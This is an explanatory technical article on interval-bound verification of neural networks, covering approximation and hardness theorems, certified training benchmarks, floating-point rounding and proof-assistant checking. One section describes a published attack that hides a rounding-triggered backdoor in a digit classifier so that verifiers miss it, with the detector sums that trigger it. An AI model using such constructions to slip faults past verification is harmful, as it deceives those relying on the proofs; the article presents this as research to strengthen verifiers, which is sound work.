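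Wang and colleagues say that the theorem also holds for zonotopes and polyhedra, because these are more precise than intervals. But zonotope and polyhedron bounds can be wider than interval bounds at an unstable ReLU, so the theorem is certain to hold for them only if the verifier intersects them with the interval bounds.

### Building the network from near-steps

The proof gives an explicit construction. Its basic part is a steep activation function that behaves almost like a step from 0 to 1. For example, the sigmoid of 92x is below 0.01 for x ≤ −0.05 and above 0.99 for x ≥ 0.05. Replacing 92 with a larger factor makes the step steeper.

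Subtracting one near-step from another gives a function that is close to 1 on a chosen interval [a, b] and close to 0 once x is more than a small distance ε outside it. Because x appears in both steps, the dependency problem could make the computed bounds too wide. But if the input interval lies inside [a, b], both steps are nearly constant on it, so the subtraction adds little width. With a step error of θ, the computed bounds lie between 1 − 2θ and 1.

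For a box with m coordinates, the construction adds m of these functions and applies another near-step to the sum. The result is close to 1 only if all m coordinates are in range, so it is a near-indicator of the box. It uses 4m + 2 ReLUs, compared with 10m − 3 in the original version by Baader and colleagues.

The next step cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of thickness δ/3. Suppose the lowest value of f is 0. For each slice, the construction adds the near-indicators of all boxes on a fine grid where f stays above the top of the slice, then applies one more near-step. The result is close to 1 where f is well above the slice and close to 0 where f is below it. Summing these results over all slices and multiplying by δ/3 approximates f.

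The interval bounds are tight because the list includes grid boxes of every size. If f is at least l on a large input box B, then for any slice well below l, some grid box on the list contains all of B. That grid box's near-indicator is close to 1 throughout B, and the pass computes a lower bound close to 1 for it. If the list contained only the smallest grid cells, B would extend over many of them. Each cell's near-indicator would vary between about 0 and 1 on B, so the lower bound on their sum would be close to 0.

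The same feature makes the network enormous. With a grid spacing of 0.1 on [0, 1], each axis has 55 intervals with endpoints on the grid, so m inputs give 55^m boxes, or about 500 million for five inputs and about 10^1364 for a 784-pixel image. Even counting only the smallest boxes gives 10^m. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but its construction is too large to use for images. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* contains a version of the theorem for rounded arithmetic.

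### How hard it is to find the range of a network

Wang and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method of construction can work in general. They consider a network f with m inputs and one output, all between 0 and 1. The task is to find two numbers, one within δ of the smallest output and one within δ of the largest.

If δ ≥ 1/2, the task is trivial, because answering 1/2 for both numbers is correct for every network. For every δ below 1/2, the task is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. This includes δ = 0.49, which allows an error of almost half the possible range on each side.

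NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which anyone can quickly check a "yes" if given a suitable hint. For "Does some input give an output above 0.9?", the hint is such an input. coNP is the class for which anyone can quickly check a "no" with a hint, such as a counterexample for "Is the output at most 0.9 for every input?" Knowing the approximate range is enough to answer hard questions of both kinds.

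The proof of NP-hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "X₁ is true, or X₂ is false, or X₃ is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network has one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and it evaluates the clauses in three steps:

1. A near-step turns each true statement into a number of at least 0.5 and each false one into a number between −0.2 and −0.1. The three numbers for a satisfied clause add up to at least 0.1, while those for an unsatisfied clause have a negative sum.
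2. With k clauses, another near-step gives each satisfied clause a value between 1/(2k) and 1/k, and each unsatisfied clause a value of −1 or less. A single unsatisfied clause therefore outweighs all the satisfied ones.
3. A final near-step returns more than 1/2 + δ if every clause is satisfied and less than 1/2 − δ if any clause fails.

Any input with a high output can be rounded to a satisfying choice, so finding one means solving the puzzle even when inputs strictly between 0 and 1 are allowed. The largest output is therefore either above 1/2 + δ or at most 1/2 − δ, and an estimate within δ of it shows which. A similar encoding proves coNP-hardness.

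Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the problem's difficulty. A statement that the exact range is [a, b] has the form "there are inputs x and y such that, for every input z, f(x) = a, f(y) = b and a ≤ f(z) ≤ b". Problems of the form "there is … such that for every …" make up the class Σ₂, and problems of the form "for every … there is …" make up Π₂. The order makes no difference here, because the condition on z does not depend on x or y, so the problem belongs to both classes. The paper calls the class of problems in both Δ₂, and calls a problem Δ₂-intermediate if it is in Δ₂ and at least as hard as everything in NP and coNP.

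Textbooks usually reserve the name Δ₂ for a possibly smaller class, the problems a fast program can solve if it can get answers to NP questions as it runs. Range approximation belongs to that class too, because binary search can find each limit of the range using questions like "is there an output above 0.75?"

The upper limit on difficulty assumes that the network runs in polynomial time and that its inputs have finite precision, but the hardness proofs need neither assumption. The claim that range approximation is strictly harder than every NP-complete problem assumes that coNP is not contained in NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

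Unless P = NP, no fast program can convert every network into one with tight interval bounds. If such a program existed, a single pass through the converted network would give the approximate range of the original, which is NP-hard to compute. The same holds for zonotopes and any other bounds that can be computed quickly. This worst-case result does not imply that the networks people train are hard to verify, and verifiers now handle most ACAS Xu problems in seconds.

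### Three points that defeat every ReLU network

The remaining theorems concern what tight networks can't do, however large they are. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider a data set of three points on a line: −2 with label −1, 0 with label +1 and 2 with label −1. A network classifies a point by the sign of its output. Adjacent points are 2 apart, so their neighbourhoods don't overlap unless the radius exceeds 1.

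The function 1 − |x| has the correct sign at every distance below 1 from each of the three points. By the theorem, there is no ReLU network of any size or shape for which interval analysis can prove the sign correct around all three points for every radius below 1.

A network that succeeded would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity its output would be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network has the same output v at two inputs p < q, there is an interval [a, b] strictly between p and q whose computed bounds contain v. For p = −1, q = 1 and v = 0, [a, b] lies inside [−r, r] for some r < 1. By monotonicity, the computed bounds for [−r, r] also contain 0, so the interval pass cannot prove the output is positive there.

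The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes 1 − |x|, shows where the unwanted 0 comes from. The two ReLUs return (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Both pairs add up to 1, and so does their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). No input produces this midpoint, because one of the two ReLUs always returns 0. But for the input interval [−0.5, 0.5], the interval pass bounds each ReLU separately between 0 and 0.5, so it includes the midpoint and therefore the output 0. The interval pass can prove robustness around 0 only for radii below 0.5.

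### A robust network with the same bounds everywhere

Mirman and colleagues open with a figure of a network that is robust around three points, but for which interval analysis returns [−1, 1] on each of the input intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. After the second affine layer, the computed boxes for different inputs overlap even where the actual values do not. Because [−1, 1] contains both signs, it does not determine the class.

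Their paper also gives a formula for a robust one-hidden-layer network for any finite set of labelled points on a line, and it can be used to reproduce this behaviour. For the three points, the formula simplifies to

f(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x + 4) + 1.5·ReLU(x + 2) − 2·ReLU(x) + 1.5·ReLU(x − 2) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 4).

This function equals −1, 1 and −1 at the three points and runs in straight lines between them. Adding a layer that cuts off values below −1 and above 1 leaves the function unchanged, because its true values never leave that range. The interval pass gives:

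| Input interval | Exact range | Bounds before the cut-off | Final bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, −1] | [−1, 0] | [−1.5, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [−3, 3] | [−1, 1] |
| [1, 3] | [−1, 0] | [−5, 4.5] | [−1, 1] |

On the middle interval, for instance, the first three terms lie in [−2.5, −1.5], [1.5, 4.5] and [−2, 0], and the others are 0. Adding the endpoints gives [−3, 3].

The bounds get wider from left to right because each ReLU in the formula is active everywhere to the right of its turning point and adds to the computed width there, even where the slopes cancel in the actual function. The interval pass can prove radii up to just under 1/2 for the left point, 1/4 for the middle one and 2/11 for the right one. The true radius is 1 for all three.

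### The limit for one hidden layer

This build-up is the idea behind the second impossibility theorem. It concerns the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose output at each point is exactly 1 or −1. For a fixed radius α between 0 and 1, no such network lets interval analysis prove the correct sign on [x − α, x + α] around every point x once there are

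⌈2/α⌉ + 5

or more points. The brackets mean rounding up. That makes seven points for α = 1, nine for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

Each time the function changes direction, some ReLU must become active or inactive. Some ReLUs can be active to the left of their breakpoints and others to the right, which spreads the excess width over both ends of the row, but with enough points the excess still becomes too large at one end. If the network doesn't have to be verifiable with intervals, one hidden layer is always enough, as the formula above shows.

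A second hidden layer removes the limit. Choose a small number η > 0 and define a ramp around each boundary c between two neighbouring points:

s_c(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU((c + η − x)/(2η))).

The ramp s_c is 0 up to c − η and 1 from c + η onwards, and the interval pass computes both values exactly. The network starts with the label of the leftmost point, adds 2·s_c at each boundary where the label changes from −1 to +1, and subtracts 2·s_c where it changes back. Every ramp is constant on the box of radius 1 − η around any of the points, so the output interval there is the single value 1 or −1. With η = 0.01, 48 ReLUs are enough for 25 points and a radius of 0.99, whereas a single hidden layer can't achieve even a radius of 0.1 with any number of ReLUs.

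### Why the theorems are compatible

Both Baader and Mirman took part in proving the positive and the negative theorem, and the two can look contradictory. Applied to the three points, however, they make different claims:

- For every radius α < 1, there is a network that interval analysis can prove correct at radius α.
- There is no network that interval analysis can prove correct at every radius α < 1.

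The difference is the order of "for every" and "there is". In the same way, for every number below 1 there is a larger number that is still below 1, but no number below 1 is larger than all the others.

The two-layer network with η = 0.01 makes this concrete. For the three points it is

f(x) = −1 + 2·s₋₁(x) − 2·s₁(x).

The interval pass proves the correct sign around the outer points at every radius below 1, but around the middle point only at radii below 0.995. This second limit is 1 − η/2, so a smaller η brings it closer to 1, though it stays below 1. A smaller η also makes the ramps steeper, since their slope is 1/(2η).

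No single η is enough because the margin shrinks to 0 as r approaches 1. On [−r, r], the smallest value of 1 − |x| is 1 − r. The positive theorem gives a network whose bounds are within δ of the true bounds, so it guarantees a positive lower bound only if r < 1 − δ. Any δ > 0 therefore leaves the radii 1 − δ ≤ r < 1 uncovered, and the theorem does not apply to δ = 0.

The two theorems also cover different boxes. The positive theorem covers every box in the region, including [−1, 1], but allows an error on each one. The negative theorem covers only boxes around the three points, but these include boxes arbitrarily close to the class boundary, and it allows no wrong sign. The robustness result of Wang and colleagues avoids the conflict by assuming a fixed radius and a classifier that never touches the boundary within it.

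Mirman and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation for the poor results of certified training. At the time, the best methods could certify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% correctly. The three-point theorem supports this explanation only weakly. Benchmarks use a fixed radius, and if that radius is less than half the distance between images of different classes, the theorem does not rule out a network that intervals can verify perfectly. The difficulty of finding such a network, or the size it would need, could explain the gap just as well. The one-hidden-layer theorem does apply to fixed radii, but image classifiers have more layers.

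### Training with interval bounds

In practice, developers look for suitable weights by including the interval bounds in the training objective. Let y be the correct label of a training image, and let zᵢ be the score of y minus the score of another label i. The network classifies the image correctly if every zᵢ is positive. The usual cross-entropy loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = log(1 + Σ e^(−zᵢ)), with the sum over all labels i ≠ y.

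Interval training draws a box of radius ε around the image and computes a lower limit z̲ᵢ for each difference. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines IBP for classifiers by these limits. The IBP loss puts them in place of the actual differences:

L_IBP = log(1 + Σ e^(−z̲ᵢ)).

Since no point in the box has a difference below z̲ᵢ, this loss is at least as large as the loss at the worst point of the box. Adversarial training, the main alternative, uses an attack algorithm to find a bad point and trains on the loss there. That gives a lower estimate:

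loss at the attack ≤ worst loss in the box ≤ L_IBP.

In the earlier example with scores s_A in [1, 4] and s_B in [0, 2], the separate intervals give a lower limit of −1 for s_A − s_B and a loss of 1.31. Subtracting the scores before computing the interval gives a lower limit of 1 and a loss of 0.31, which is the true worst-case loss. Training with the separate intervals would adjust the network to correct an error it can't make.

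Training also requires calculating how the loss changes with each weight. Tsay (2026) points out in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* that ordinary software can differentiate the bounds because, like the network itself, they consist of affine operations and maxima. Tsay's networks replace complicated functions inside optimisation problems, where each unstable ReLU adds a yes-or-no variable. Adding penalties for wide bounds, unstable ReLUs and loose linear relaxations to the training objective reduced solving times by a factor of up to 10,000, while the networks stayed about as accurate.

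Lowering the IBP loss favours small absolute weights, especially on inputs with wide intervals, because an affine unit has output radius Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ. It also favours paths whose contributions have the same sign, since cancelling paths widen the computed interval without widening the true one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Mao and colleagues that training with IBP brings the computed bounds closer to the true ones, while training with other bounds does not. Training for certified robustness also leaves fewer unstable ReLUs.

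This is why interval analysis can work well on networks trained for it and fail on others. Krukowski and colleagues likewise describe the bounds as reasonable during robust training but too wide for networks trained in the ordinary way. Even much stronger verifiers have trouble with networks not trained for verification. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, used branch and bound with up to 600 seconds per image on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. At a radius of 2/255, the method certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images, although the network had withstood a strong set of attacks on about 73% of the full test set.

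### What the training costs

Small weights and fewer cancellations make a network easier to bound but also limit what it can learn. Telling a cat from a dog may depend on the difference between two features that usually rise and fall together, and the interval bounds on such a difference are wide. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with plain IBP at a radius of 2/255 reaches an ordinary accuracy of 67.49%, compared with 88.67% for the same architecture with adversarial training.

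Gowal and colleagues made IBP a standard training method in 2018. Networks trained with tighter bounds usually did worse than those trained with IBP, even though tighter bounds penalise fewer errors that cannot occur. One explanation, which Melis and colleagues attribute to Jovanović and co-authors, is that tighter bounds change less smoothly with the weights, which makes them harder to improve during training.

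Later methods therefore kept the loose interval bounds but gave them less influence. The simplest, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_IBP.

Setting α = 1 gives pure interval training, and α = 0 gives pure adversarial training. SABR instead computes interval bounds for a smaller box around a point found by an attack. With SABR, or with α below 1, the loss is no longer an upper limit on the worst-case loss. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a separate verifier has to check it after training.

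In 2026, De Palma and then Melis and colleagues added a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the new network to produce values similar to the teacher's just before the last layer, and mixes attack results with interval bounds throughout. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the new network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original image, and adds the ordinary IBP loss.

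The weight α can be very small. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with 200 classes, Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering α steadily improved ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy also improved at first, because the network classified more images correctly, but it collapsed when α became too small for the verifier to complete its proofs.

### The best accuracies in 2026

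Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the box. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with published results for earlier methods. The three methods in the table below all use the same seven-layer type of ReLU network. A radius of 8/255 lets every colour value change by eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Each entry gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent:

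| Images and radius | Plain IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26 | – | 99.25 / 98.53 |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | – | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

In all five settings, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in the comparison, but CC-Dist has higher ordinary accuracy wherever both have results. De Palma also reports results for CC-Dist on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with the images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. CC-Dist has an ordinary accuracy of 28.62% there and a certified accuracy of 14.12% at a radius of 1/255.

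AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist in certified accuracy is small, between 0.31 and 0.48 points. De Palma trained CC-Dist six times for each setting, and the 95% confidence intervals for its mean certified accuracy were ±0.24 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ±0.50 at 8/255 and ±0.21 points on TinyImageNet. AD-CERT's lead is smaller than this uncertainty only at 8/255. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy at 2/255 fell from 64.60% to 59.80%, so tuning can matter more than the choice of method.

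Intervals shaped AD-CERT's weights during training, but Melis and colleagues verified it with α,β-CROWN, a stronger method. These figures therefore do not show what a single interval pass can prove.

Better verification would add little for these networks. At 2/255, AD-CERT withstands the attacks on 68.39% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and the verifier certifies 65.08%, so a perfect verifier could certify at most 3.31 points more. At 8/255 the gap is 0.85 points. Training loses far more accuracy. The teacher at 8/255 classifies 73.55% of unaltered images correctly, nearly 20 points more than the certified network.

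Progress has also been slowest at the larger radius. Since plain IBP, certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen by about half a point for ReLU networks, and most of the improvement has been in ordinary accuracy. SortNet, a different kind of network, does better, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% ordinary accuracy. Its scores can never change by more than the largest change in any input, so it doesn't depend on interval training to limit its outputs. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at this radius. At 2/255, however, SortNet certifies only 56.94%, about 8 points less than AD-CERT, and on TinyImageNet it does worse than even plain IBP.

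## Rounding errors and machine-checked bounds

The soundness proof for an interval pass assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits (24 in single precision and 53 in double precision). Most exact results need more digits, so the computer rounds after nearly every operation. Rounding affects both the verifier's bounds and the deployed network's outputs, which are often computed on different hardware. The network's output can therefore fall outside the computed bounds even if the formulas for those bounds are correct.

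### A bound on the wrong side

Computers normally round to the nearest floating-point number and break ties by choosing the one whose last binary digit is 0. Let ω = 2^24 = 16,777,216. Single precision includes every whole number up to ω, but only the even ones from ω to 2ω. Suppose a verifier needs an upper bound on x + 1, where x is at most ω. The exact bound, ω + 1, lies halfway between ω and ω + 2, so the computer rounds it to ω, which is 1 too low.

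An error of 1 in 17 million can become significant if a later step subtracts ω. In single precision, ω + 1 − ω gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, although the exact value is 1. A verifier that rounded this way would accept the false claim that the result is at most 0.5.

### Outward rounding

The remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, ω + 1 becomes [ω, ω + 2], and subtracting ω leaves [0, 2], which contains 1. The limits of the input box need the same rounding, because a tolerance such as 0.1 has no exact binary form. The interval for each operation then contains the exact result, so the induction over the layers still works, with slightly wider intervals.

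Ordinary processors can round up or down, but switching between the two takes time. Many verifiers use graphics processors through the software library PyTorch, which gives no control over the direction of rounding, as Tsao and Talbot point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper. A sound verifier on a graphics processor therefore needs its own routines in place of PyTorch's highly optimised ones. The paper doesn't measure how much this slows the verifier.

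Outward rounding widens intervals less when the arithmetic uses more digits. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues have an algorithm that bounds how steeply a network's output can change. They implemented it in arbitrary-precision interval arithmetic, which lets the user choose the number of digits. The bounds are sound at any precision because the endpoints always round outwards. But this arithmetic runs in software, which makes it much slower than the processor's built-in operations.

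### Wrong verdicts in current verifiers

Tsao and Talbot tested four existing verifiers, and their own program JET, on nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a benchmark in the 2025 verification competition. They switched off the attacks that some verifiers run first to look for counterexamples, and allowed five minutes per problem.

Two of the smallest problems have counterexamples, which Marabou, JET and a verifier called NeuralSAT all found. α,β-CROWN reported both properties as proved on an ordinary processor, and one as proved and the other as unknown on a graphics processor. PyRAT's graphics-processor version, which does not round outwards, also reported both as proved. Its ordinary-processor version rounds outwards and gave no wrong verdicts, but finished only one of the nine problems.

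Nine problems are a small sample, and the experiment does not establish that rounding caused the wrong verdicts. In the competition, α,β-CROWN made no errors on this benchmark, but its settings there included the attacks and a separate optimisation solver.

JET combines outward rounding with constraint propagation, which treats each operation as an equation that can narrow the interval for every number in it. For example, JET uses a = b + c to derive new limits on b and c as well as on a. Like Thrun's 1994 method, JET assumes that the property is false and looks for a contradiction, which in JET is an empty interval.

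The steering network from the earlier examples shows how this can help. Its hidden units compute h₁ = 2x + 3y and h₂ = x + y, with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], and its output h₁ − h₂ must stay below 20. The interval pass gives [11, 27] for h₁, [5, 11] for h₂ and [0, 22] for the output, so it fails. Now assume that the output is at least 20:

- h₁ equals the output plus h₂, so it is at least 20 + 5 = 25.
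- h₂ equals h₁ minus the output, so it is at most 27 − 20 = 7.
- 3y equals h₁ − 2x, so it is at least 25 − 12 = 13, and y is at least 4.33.
- x equals h₂ − y, so it is at most 7 − 4.33 = 2.67.

But x is at least 4, so the assumption was wrong and the property holds. No split was necessary.

When propagation is inconclusive for a box, JET halves the box along its widest input interval, and it stops splitting boxes narrower than 10^(−6). In the experiment, it found the two counterexamples but timed out on the other seven problems, so it has not yet proved any property on this benchmark.

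### Networks that add in a different order

Outward rounding keeps bounds valid for the real-valued network, but the deployed network also rounds its results. Suppose a unit adds 1, 1 and ω in single precision, where ω is large enough that ω + 1 rounds to ω. A verifier that adds the two ones first gets exactly ω + 2 and returns the interval [ω + 2, ω + 2], which is correct for real numbers. A deployed network that starts with ω still has ω after adding each 1, so its output lies outside the interval.

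Such differences are common. Graphics processors divide long sums among many parallel units. The order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software or the number of inputs in a batch, and can even change from run to run.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used rounding error to build an attack. They added a detector unit to a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained to be robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The detector computes a constant sum whose rounded value depends on the precision or the order of addition. Certain values activate a backdoor that makes the network give wrong labels. The network classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly when the backdoor is inactive and 0.11% when it is active.

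Szász's group tested the order detectors by running the networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and batches of 1 or 10 images. The group then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. In the table, ω is 2^24 for single precision and 2^53 for double precision.

| Detector | Sum, from left to right | Exact value | Backdoor active at | Active in | Missed by |
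|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | 1 | 0 | single precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1 | 15 rounds of four times ω/4, then 1, then four times −ω/4 | 15 | any value except 0 | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 512 times 1/256, then ω, then −ω | 2 | 0 | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 512 times 1, then ω, then −ω | 512 | 0 | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

With Order 1, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 deactivated the backdoor in PyTorch on a graphics processor. The exact sum is 15, so the real-valued network also contains the fault, and any verifier that is sound for real numbers must find it. In the other three rows, the exact sum gives normal behaviour, so the verifiers' proofs can be correct for the real-valued network and still fail for the deployed one.

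One configuration of β-CROWN ran in single precision, so it was tested with a precision detector that has the opposite trigger and activates the backdoor at 1. Exact arithmetic also gives 1, so the fault this verifier missed was in the real-valued network. Outward rounding would have prevented the miss.

DeepPoly, the zonotope verifier DeepZ and their two refined versions caught Order 2. Szász and colleagues attribute this to lucky details, such as wider intervals or a different order of addition inside the verifier. Missing Order 3 is a less serious failure, because it never became active in the eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still cover it, because nobody can easily list every order that a complex system might use.

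### Restoring the guarantee

The guarantee holds again if the interval pass adds in the same order and at the same precision as the deployed network, and rounds outwards. This works because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If x ≥ l and y ≥ p, the rounded value of x + y is at least the rounded value of l + p, which is at least l + p rounded down. The same argument applies to the upper limit, and induction extends it to the whole sum.

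If the deployed network may add numbers in several orders, the bounds must cover all of them. Finding the order that gives the smallest sum is difficult, and sorting the numbers doesn't solve the problem. With rounding to nearest, adding ω, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25 from largest to smallest gives ω + 6, while adding them from smallest to largest gives ω + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. They expect practical solutions to need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed, known order.

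They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. It keeps a fixed number of digits after the binary point, so addition is exact in any order as long as the sums stay within the available range. Only the products need rounding, and the rounding error has a known limit.

### Intervals of floating-point numbers

A verifier can also use intervals of floating-point numbers, which match the arithmetic of the deployed network. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* defines ⟨a, b⟩ as the set of floating-point numbers from a to b, where the endpoints may be infinite. An extra element, ⊤, stands for all floating-point values, including NaN ("not a number"), the result of undefined operations such as ∞ − ∞. If an operation might return NaN, its interval version returns ⊤.

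This domain is finite because single precision has about 4.3 billion values other than NaN, which give about 9 × 10^18 intervals. The endpoints are rounded to nearest, as in the network itself, so ω + 1 gives ⟨ω, ω⟩. This interval omits the exact sum but contains the only result the network can produce. As before, the intervals are sound only for the stated order of addition, here left to right.

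The approximation theorem is stronger for floating-point arithmetic than for real numbers, because there is no error δ. For any function f on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network whose interval pass returns exactly the smallest and largest values of f on every box, after those values are rounded to floating-point numbers. So for any robust floating-point classifier, there is a network that gives the same labels on the chosen inputs and that an interval pass can prove robust around each of them.

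The number format needs at least 5 bits for the exponent and 3 for the fraction, which all the common 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats have. The activation function must meet three conditions:

- It returns exactly 0 for one input and a value of moderate size for another, and stays between those two values for all inputs between them.
- It has a threshold between two neighbouring floating-point numbers that separates its lower values from its higher ones.
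- It does not grow too quickly on either side of that threshold.

ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh all qualify if the computer rounds their values correctly. Even the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, qualifies. With real numbers, it could only produce affine networks, but rounding makes the additions and multiplications slightly nonlinear, and the construction uses this nonlinearity.

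The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem for three points on a line. That theorem depends on radii that come arbitrarily close to 1, but floating-point arithmetic has a largest number below 1. Like the real-valued theorem, the result shows only that suitable weights exist.

### Checking bounds in a proof assistant

Correct interval rules don't guarantee correct bounds if the verifier's code contains a mistake, or if the verifier analyses a slightly different network from the one in use. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses both risks with Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every proof. TorchLean uses a single definition of each network for running it, computing bounds and checking proofs.

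Lean proofs show that the interval rules are sound for a selected set of operations, and an induction extends this to whole networks. TorchLean also contains a bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic, with proofs that intervals computed in this model with outward rounding contain the exact results. Operations outside the proved set use conservative substitute rules or remain unsupported.

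An outside program such as α,β-CROWN can supply stronger bounds in a certificate, which contains intervals for the ReLU inputs, linear bounds for each unit, the chosen slopes and any assumptions about which ReLUs are active. TorchLean's checker recomputes each step from the network's definition, rejects bounds that don't match, and then tests the property. If the outside program makes a mistake, the checker should therefore reject the certificate rather than accept a false proof.

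Several parts still require trust:

- the script that converts a network and its property from standard file formats
- the fast floating-point arithmetic in which the checker repeated the benchmark calculations, because Lean's kernel cannot reason about it
- the code for graphics processors
- an outside library that bounds functions such as tanh
- the match between the single-precision model and the actual hardware, including its order of addition.

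A theorem about a deployed network must explicitly assume that the hardware's arithmetic matches the arithmetic used in the proof. Stating this assumption makes the gap that Szász and colleagues exploit visible, but does not close it.

Of 30 robustness problems with handwritten digits, TorchLean proved none with plain intervals and six with linear bounds. An outside version of α-CROWN reported 13, but these count as TorchLean results only after the checker has repeated them. Modelling the arithmetic exactly is also slow. One step in designing a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in the single-precision model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

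### When rounding is negligible

These failures are arguably artificial. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a unit that adds and then subtracts 16,777,216, and typical rounding errors are tiny. Tsao and Talbot also gave the optimisation program Gurobi a system of equations with six unknown angles. Three of its answers fell outside the intervals from a sound solver, by at most about 3 × 10^(−14).

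A standard result in numerical analysis shows when the objection is right. If a computer adds n numbers in any order, rounding to nearest and without overflow, the error is at most

(n − 1)·u·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2^(−24) in single precision. For the numbers ω, 1 and 1, this allowance is just over 2, and the actual error is 2 if the computer starts with ω.

If a unit receives 784 pixels between 0 and 1 through weights with an average absolute value of 0.05, the absolute values of its terms add up to at most about 39. The rounding error is then at most about 0.002, even counting the rounding of the products. A verifier can add this allowance to the unit's radius and pass it through |W| like any other radius. If the property still holds with the wider intervals, rounding cannot invalidate the proof.

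The same allowance would expose the Order 3 detector. The absolute values of its 514 terms add up to about 2ω, so the allowance is about 1,026. The interval 512 ± 1,026 contains 0, the value that activates the backdoor.

The formula works only if the deployed software uses a known precision and changes nothing except the order of the additions. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, u is 2^(−8). If the additions also use that format, the allowance for 784 terms is about three times the sum of their absolute values, which is too large to be useful.

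Splitting also makes narrow margins more likely. Branch and bound stops splitting a piece as soon as its computed bound passes the threshold, so a proof with a billion pieces may contain many that barely pass. The verifier can require every piece to pass by more than the rounding allowance, but this takes more splits. If the property has zero margin, no amount of splitting can meet that requirement, and the verifier has to follow the deployed network's arithmetic step by step.
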